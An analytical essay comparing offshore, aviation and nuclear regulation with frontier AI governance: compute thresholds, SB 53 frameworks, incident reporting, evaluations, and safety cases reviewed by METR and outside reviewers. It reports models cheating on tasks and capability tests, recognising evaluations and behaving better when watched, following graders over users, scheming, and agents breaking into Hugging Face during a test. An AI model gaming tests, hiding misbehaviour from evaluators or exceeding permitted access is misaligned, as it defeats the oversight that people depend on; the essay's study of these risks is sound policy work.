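The president of a managers' union, quoted in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Unions react to audit*, thought the audit's main criticism was that the agency too often failed to use its enforcement powers firmly enough. In the Authority's *Honestly speaking*, the agency's director general, Anne Myhrvold, called it "tough to read" that supervision had so little effect. The agency had already begun work on most of the points criticised, according to the Authority's *Report from the Auditor General call for stricter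 supervision*.

The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up* has chapters on Goliat, an incident on the drilling rig Songa Endurance and two plants on land. These cases were not a random sample, so they cannot establish how often the agency gave consent too early, but they do show that plentiful expertise is not enough if a regulator is reluctant to refuse. Close cooperation may add to that reluctance, since officials who have spent months helping an operator improve its plans may find it awkward to reject them.

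### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators of all three industries have recently changed how they use their experts. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to set an 18-month limit for deciding applications for new reactors. Applicants can fairly complain if poor management prolongs a review, but a deadline can weaken the burden of proof. A reviewer with an unanswered question near the end of the 18 months must either refuse the application or let the question go, and refusing will probably take more courage. Rewriting the regulations also occupies experienced engineers, some of whom could otherwise review applications.

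In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Approval of the design is a separate step, in which the FAA missed the danger of the MAX's flight-control software. The FAA said the change would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. That could be a good trade, since faults are easier to see during assembly than after the panels are closed, but it depends on the inspectors going to the factory floor.

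After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government split MMS's work of leasing the sea floor, collecting the revenue and regulating safety among three agencies. On 10 July 2026 the Secretary of the Interior partly reversed this reform by merging BSEE, the safety regulator, with the leasing agency to form the Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior wants to remove duplicate management and computer systems. It argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the way MMS was organised. A separate office still collects the revenue, and the existing safety rules, including SEMS, remain in force.

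*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists have questioned the merger. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, notes that an independent commission found dangerous conflicts of interest in having one agency handle both leasing and safety. Keeping revenue separate addresses part of this objection. But the order also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which could pressure safety staff not to delay drilling.

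The loss of staff may matter more than the new structure. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that by April 2026 both agencies had lost scores of employees and faced further budget cuts, while their responsibilities were growing. The Department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, or roughly nine for each offshore structure. Inspectors were evidently still visiting, but the count does not show whether the agency has enough engineers to question an unusual well design, such as a plug as deep as the one at Macondo.

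## Rules and test scores for frontier AI

Regulators of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, lack the kind of history that lets an engineer compare an unusual well with thousands of others. The laws passed so far leave most of the technical judgement to the models' developers.

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, and the European Union's AI Act covers many of the same models. ARI, an advocacy group that wants enforceable rules, reports in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that Congress is considering several proposals and that each of the three leading developers has published its own blueprint for a federal law. Most of these laws and proposals combine several forms of regulation.

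| Form | Already law | Proposed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive rules** | Limits on training compute in the EU and California, which decide who has to follow the other rules | Federal hazard levels, with required safeguards for each |
| **Management-based rules** | Duties to assess and reduce risk in the EU; frameworks that developers write for themselves in California, New York and Illinois | Similar frameworks, checked by licensed outsiders |
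| **Outcomes** | Reports of serious incidents | A duty of care, and easier lawsuits for people harmed by AI |

### How a compute threshold can miss a capable model

The EU and California both use the number of arithmetic operations used in training to decide which AI models to regulate. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

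Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens would fall just below the European threshold:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴

The threshold is much like the rule on cement plugs. A developer knows before it starts training whether the threshold will apply, and an inspector can check the figure against records of the chips used and the hours they ran. The figure also doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the model cannot affect it.

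Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and the relationship changes over time. Better training methods and cleaner data produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A small model can learn from a larger model's answers. A developer can also improve a finished model's results by giving it more time to reason, better tools, or many copies of itself to share the work, and computing power used this way does not count as training compute.

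Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A level that first took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ two years later.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
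| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

If the first model was dangerous enough to regulate, the last one is too, but neither law's threshold would cover it. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a developer could also deliberately choose a smaller training run to escape the rules, as some American firms moved chemicals off-site to stay below a regulatory limit. A company competing to build the best model has strong reasons not to do this.

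In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but acknowledged that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. Lowering the threshold every year would keep pace for a while but would also bring more and more harmless models under regulation. The EU can also designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. To use that power well, however, officials have to know what the smaller model can do, which a compute threshold doesn't require.

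### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear facilities

A proposal from November 2026 would go further by requiring developers to use specific safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes letting AI developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, when nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with required safeguards. The copy on The Washington Sun's website names no author or sponsor. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined her own framework of six principles a month earlier, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), but the November document doesn't mention her.

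Under the November proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define the hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. A separate part of the proposal covers military and intelligence uses, with independent testing before deployment and possible penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

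Unlike the state laws, a common scale would prevent developers from writing themselves easy standards. A regulator with few experts could also use them just once, to set the levels. The difficulty is deciding which level a model belongs to. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm could spread. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have to test a model to find out whether it could help somebody make a weapon. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, that agreed methods of testing for the main risks do not yet exist.

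The hazard levels would therefore be prescriptive rules that depend on test scores. A developer would also have a reason to argue for the lower level when scores were ambiguous. On the 737 MAX, a favourable classification kept some suitable rules from applying to Boeing's flight-control software. The embedded examiners could resist such arguments better than an office that only receives documents, if the government can hire people who understand the models. The companies they examine would be competing to employ those people too.

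### What a regulator can check in a self-written framework

SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law specifies which topics the framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address them. In a statement endorsing the bill, Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and that a developer would face fines for breaking the commitments in its own framework.

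*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, gives the best defence of this approach. Because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose their methods and evidence so that later laws can be better informed. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

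Verifying those claims takes very different amounts of expertise, depending on the question.

| Question for the regulator | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the published framework cover every required topic? | Reading the developer's website |
| Did the developer publish a report on a new model by the time it released the model? | Comparing two dates |
| Did it do what its framework promised? | Internal records, or an employee who is willing to talk |
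| Did its tests bring out everything the model can do? | Access to the model, and people who know how to test it |
| Are its limits on risk strict enough? | An agreed standard of what is acceptable |
| Does the framework leave out a serious danger? | Somebody who can think of the danger independently |

An official with no technical training can answer the first two questions, but the answers reveal almost nothing about risk. The last two matter most, and SB 53 does not require the developer to get them right. ARI's main complaint about the state laws is that none of them requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

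The fines can even give developers a reason to be vague, and company lawyers will notice this long before officials do. Suppose one developer promises ten days of outside testing before every release but stops after eight, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does one day. The first has broken its framework and could be fined. The second has complied, although its model has had much less testing.

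A developer can also lower its own standards. SB 53 lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Publication at least lets journalists, rivals and lawmakers see and question such changes, which they cannot do with Britain's confidential offshore safety cases.

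Publication also lets people compare developers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined the frameworks of twelve developers. The elements it found include *capability thresholds* (levels of ability at which a model would need new safeguards), measures to prevent theft of the model, and restrictions on how people can use it. An official can ask why one company's threshold is looser than another's. But comparison will not reveal a danger that all twelve have missed, and companies that read one another's frameworks are likely to miss the same dangers.

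Ziosi and her co-authors acknowledge that much remains undecided, including how detailed the frameworks should be. They say California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. Their own careers illustrate how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. This does not make their analysis wrong, but a regulator will have trouble finding advice that is independent of developers. Brundage (2026) similarly warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

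A bill in the House of Representatives is meant to close this gap with outside checks. According to Roll Call (2026), the June 2026 draft would require large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed through a centre at NIST. Twice a year, the verifier would check the developer's compliance with the law and assess whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

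This would be a substantial improvement on SB 53, because someone would have to assess whether the framework was adequate. As with American offshore auditors, though, the developer would hire the firm that judges it. Licensing helps only if the licensing body knows enough to recognise poor work and is willing to withdraw a licence. Verifiers would also need to agree on what "adequate" means, or developers could choose the one with the most lenient definition.

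### Incident reports, lawsuits and the 50-death trigger

Outcome-based rules don't require agreement on what a good framework looks like. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. These reports could serve as an outcome measure for AI, as gas-leak records do for offshore oil.

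But somebody has to decide what counts as an incident. Under the California law, one type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer's staff will usually be the first to judge whether the model deceived anybody and whether the risk rose materially. Managers at Dallas-Fort Worth faced a simpler question, how far apart two aircraft were, and still misclassified dozens of events. An AI developer that looks harder for deception will also find more of it, so its count may rise while a careless competitor reports nothing.

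Legislators have also considered liability, which makes a developer pay for harm regardless of what its paperwork says. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft of October 2026 that would make it easier to sue developers. An Illinois bill would instead have protected developers from some lawsuits, even where AI materially enabled someone to create or use a biological or nuclear weapon, according to Fortune (April 2026). Anthropic opposed that bill and supported another that would require public safety plans and incident reports.

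The threat of a large court judgment gives developers a reason to care about dangers that no official has thought of. It works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It also gives engineers under scrutiny by the company's lawyers a reason not to write down their suspicions, since the documents may end up in court.

American bills usually reserve their strongest measures for *catastrophic risks*. CSIS found that all the current US bills it compared define these by deaths (more than 50 or 100) or by damage (more than $1 billion). *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident.

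The bill's threshold of 50 deaths resembles an outcome metric, but the law can apply before anyone has died. It refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident, so somebody has to predict it. Anthropic's draft bill shows how much a rule's effect depends on who must make the prediction and how certain it has to be. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that under the draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

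Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of ten deaths a year, which any offshore regulator would regard as intolerable. Yet a government lawyer would struggle to show that the attack was imminent, because it probably will not happen in the next 50 years. A safety case regime would require the developer to justify the risk, whereas the draft would require the government to prove the danger using evidence that the developer mostly controls. The draft does protect developers from an official who blocks a useful model on a hunch, and courts offer some protection against political pressure.

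### Test scores as outcome metrics

Regulators that cannot wait for disasters can look at *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A test of capability might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, while a test of behaviour might give it chances to cheat and count how often it does. The results are outcome metrics of the kind called precursor indicators, because a model that cheats in a test has not yet harmed anyone.

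A developer can run the same test thousands of times in a day, so chance need not distort a test score as much as it distorts a count of gas leaks. Testing can still miss rare failures, since 10,000 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 2 in 10,000, or 200 failures in every million uses. A more serious concern is that a good score may not mean good behaviour outside the test.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. One test measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on similar cases improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. When they trained a model on the rather different task of advising people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude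 should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

Two models can therefore have equally good scores for very different reasons, and a regulator that sees only the scores cannot tell them apart. It would need to know what the developer trained the model on, or keep some tests secret. The contractors in Texarkana taught to the test on purpose, but a developer could do it by accident if its training data included material resembling a published test. These experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because they used older models and one company's tests.

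The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, compared how often models from several developers cheated on their assigned tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

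A company choosing a model to run its accounts has good reason to prefer one that cheats in 1 run out of 100 over one that cheats in half of them. The cheating rates of the two Google models also differ almost eightfold, so knowing the developer is a poor substitute for testing each model.

A legal limit of, say, 5 percent would be less useful. Developers above the limit would have a strong reason to train their models on situations like the 25 scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training can raise a score without improving anything else. Twenty-five scenarios is also a small sample, however many times Gray Swan runs each one. Nobody knows how to sample at random from all the situations in which a model might cheat, and even if Gray Swan had done so, a model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11 percent of the rest.

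Cheating can also make capability tests unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of text by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated computer system while following set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs.

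These errors probably make models look more dangerous than they are, because a model that finds the answer by a trick gets credit for a skill it may not have. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, 12 of them by cheating. If a developer's framework required extra safeguards at 35 completed tasks, the model would trigger them although it had shown the skill only 28 times. A regulator worried about false passes would prefer this mistake to the opposite one. But the cheating is itself worrying, and an evaluator who does not read the run records will miss it. NIST has warned that cheating may become a larger threat to tests as models get better at finding new ways to do it.

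### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Its training data includes a great deal of writing about how people test AI models, and many tests look artificial.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Given one random example of each, the best model would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

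A model's ability to recognise a test does harm only if it changes how the model behaves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives some reason to think it will. Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader usually rewards what users want, so an observer cannot tell which of the two the model is following. To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions, which had been through more reinforcement learning, followed the grader more often.

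This was one run of an older model without safety training, so released models may behave differently. The result still matters to a regulator, because anyone who tests a model and acts on the score is a kind of grader. If training favours doing whatever the grader appears to want, a good score may show only that the model identified what the regulator was looking for.

The effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real uses, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, the rate that the evaluator measures is:

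10% × (1 − *q*)

A falling rate of misbehaviour in tests is weak evidence of improvement when models are also becoming better at recognising tests. In an invented example, a model and its successor both misbehave 10 percent of the time in use, but never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises half of its tests and the second recognises 90 percent, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 5 percent and 1 percent. The evaluator would report that misbehaviour had fallen by four fifths, although behaviour in use had not changed.

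Keeping a test secret helps prevent training on it, but is less effective at preventing a model from recognising that it is being tested, because a model can recognise an unfamiliar test by its style. Evaluators can make tests more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use, as Reynaert and Sallee did for cars. A developer has plenty of such records for everyday misbehaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, and a regulator could ask for a sample, but nobody has equivalent records of models helping to cause mass deaths.

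### No disasters to learn from

Offshore regulators can study past blowouts to see which warnings came before them. AI regulators can study documented incidents, and Ziosi and her co-authors mention models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But the disasters that the laws mainly address have not happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first such attack as still to come. It therefore relies on two invented scenarios, and offers nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

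Nobody can calculate how closely any test score relates to the chance of a catastrophe. Norway's offshore agency could weight a gas leak more heavily than a minor fire because engineers knew something about how leaks turn into explosions. A regulator combining a model's cheating rate, hacking score and knowledge of biology into one figure would have to guess the weights. The November proposal to test hazard levels against real incidents would face the same difficulty, since the incidents so far are mild compared with the dangers at the top of the scale.

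Waiting for more data would help less with frontier AI than it does in aviation. An airliner type flies for decades with fairly small changes, so its past record is some evidence of how safe next year's flights will be. AI developers replace their models within months, and a year without disaster from one model is poor evidence about a successor that can do things the earlier model could not.

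## Safety cases for frontier AI and their outside reviews

A regulator that can learn little about a new model from its predecessors' records needs some other reason to think the model is safe. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed that developers provide one by writing safety cases. Clymer and colleagues noted that six British industries already used them. Buhl and colleagues cited nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as precedents, but acknowledged that it was unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like.

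The idea spread quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up safety cases as a research topic the same year and sketched possible arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that its model cannot cause a particular harm. In a *control* argument, it claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. A developer can also argue that training has left the model with no inclination to try. Inability is the easiest to argue while models are weak, but the argument no longer works once they are strong.

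### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Clymer and colleagues focused on the decision to deploy a model, but models can also do damage before any customer uses them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, would require a developer to document its safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

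Bu Shuqing gives the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The argument must cover how the developer trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

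The automatic pause is the hardest of these measures to game because it is a small prescriptive rule inside the safety case and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. Someone could still game it by setting the alarm to rarely classify alerts as high-priority.

The dissent report puts into practice the idea of having someone argue that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues had suggested a similar document, called a "risk case", for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor, Haddon-Cave, meant them to replace safety cases. This is mostly an objection to the name, because Haddon-Cave wanted one document with a more honest title, whereas a dissent report is a second document by a different author.

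However, that author still works for OpenAI. In 2026 the company dismissed three safety employees, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they used to. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. But if they are right that former colleagues are afraid, the guidelines have a serious problem, because an employee who fears dismissal will write a mild dissent report.

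### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case in 2025. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
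2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

*Stealth* here means getting around oversight unnoticed, with the skill of the most capable humans. *Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own analysis of possible threats, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The tests used simpler tasks as stand-ins for real sabotage. DeepMind found no worrying level of either ability and released the tests for others to use.

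This argument is attractive because DeepMind did not have to prove that Gemini's aims were good, which is a much harder problem. The conclusion would also hold if Gemini had only one of the two abilities.

But the tests support only the second step, that Gemini lacks one of the abilities. Suppose a reader is 99 percent confident of that, but only 70 percent confident that a schemer needs both abilities. If the two judgements are independent, the argument justifies about 69 percent confidence in the conclusion (0.99 × 0.70). Perfect tests would raise this to only 70 percent.

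### Six reviewers, four months of work

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a review by six outsiders from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of work for one person in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

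The review team followed Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. Two members then checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, to avoid depending on DeepMind's list. It also drafted arguments for the opposite conclusion.

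Much of the trouble lay in what DeepMind had left undefined.

| Part of the safety case | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" | How many deaths or how much damage would count |
| The AI model | Whether this meant only the language model, or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails |
| "Internal deployment" | Whether some DeepMind teams would use the model, or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
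| Period of validity | How long the case would hold, and what behaviour by the model would end it |

Elsewhere DeepMind had written that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe. That is a reasonable policy position for a company, but it makes the safety case very hard to refute. If a model did $500 million of damage, DeepMind could reply that the harm was not severe. The reviewers thought that the developer has to define the term until society settles the question. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

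### A faulty update as a counter-example

The reviewers' most damaging criticism concerns the first step. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported this premise. The reviewers found no formal threat model and no worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI models with human employees.

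They then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change without having to hide anything, and the normal checks failed to stop it.

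Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so it is weaker evidence than CrowdStrike's. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, and that a scheming model would have to find a change that does great damage and still looks innocent, which is harder than making a mistake. That reply supports the claim that the model would need some stealth, but not that it would need as much as the most skilled humans have. The CrowdStrike update is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind stated it.

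The evidence on situational awareness was also weaker than DeepMind suggested. The reviewers concluded that the papers DeepMind cited show that such awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but not that severe harm requires the "basic" level DeepMind had chosen as its minimum.

This does not mean Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, but the tests could not justify as much confidence as DeepMind placed in them in its safety case, and better scores would not have helped. The reviewers also pointed out that a model could cause severe harm simply by being unreliable. The safety case did not make clear whether it covered mistakes, or people misusing a model that is also scheming.

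Any inability argument about AI may hold for only a limited time. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are working to increase it, even though its absence is supposed to make the model safe. This differs from the oil industry, where companies' research does not aim to make gas more hazardous.

The reviewers also read DeepMind's safety framework and its published description of the model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. Campbell's law suggests that the difference matters, because developers have little reason to distort an argument that no decision depends on. DeepMind itself listed some possible defeaters of its argument. A developer whose product launch depended on the safety case might be less candid, so this case may be a poor guide to how developers would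 behave under regulation.

### What METR agreed with, and why

Anthropic made a longer argument about its own models in its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Misalignment* means that a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend, and scheming is one way it could show. Anthropic makes eight main claims, based on several different grounds, to argue that the risk from misalignment is low.

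| Ground | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Ability | Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Inclination | The misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and severe misalignment across all situations that it has failed to notice is very unlikely |
| Safeguards | It would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm, but is only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has severe misalignment that nobody has noticed |
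| Completeness | It has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and the risk that somebody deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low |

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence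 suggested.

Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but quite misleading, because METR might have sent the document back under the British offshore standard of a reasoned case, even though it thought the risk was low.

The difference matters for the next model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance of trying if it is able, and a 30 percent chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The total risk is:

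0.01 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03%

If a successor has a 50 percent chance of having the necessary capability and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1.5 percent, a fiftyfold increase. Anthropic would then have to rely on its claims about inclination and safeguards, which METR found much less convincing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic had argued a year earlier that one of its assessments would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Extending an assessment this way is only as reliable as the developer's ability to notice when a new model falls outside that scope.

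### More access, less to publish

METR's October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticise its reasoning but could not check its evidence against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording and details of method but did not change its conclusions.

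For a second review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

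The difficulty here may have been real uncertainty, rather than the familiar problem of an operator crossing its own warning line without saying so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

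Outsiders cannot judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Greater access made METR's judgement better informed but harder for anyone else to check. British offshore safety cases are also secret, but the officials who read them work for a public body with legal powers. METR worked under an agreement that let the developer redact METR's report.

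### Westover's stamp of approval

Some people in the AI industry want to use safety cases to slow AI development to a safe pace. A developer would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it failed, it would have to halt development until it addressed their concerns. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that dangerous development would probably continue "with a stamp of approval".

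He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors will therefore, he thinks, have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated documents, while the pressure to keep developing AI will be strong. He expects their methods to produce no strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. He also worries about favouritism, because without a clear standard an auditor can treat two equally risky companies differently.

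Westover's objection depends on auditors approving dangerous models without a compelling safety case. If honest auditors refused every such model, the safety case regime would amount to a ban, but Westover has good reason to doubt that they would. The Norwegian authorities had plenty of experts and still let the Goliat platform start up too early. An auditor who blocked a leading model because its developer had failed to prove it safe would face much greater pressure, and would have no visible physical fault to cite in support of the decision.

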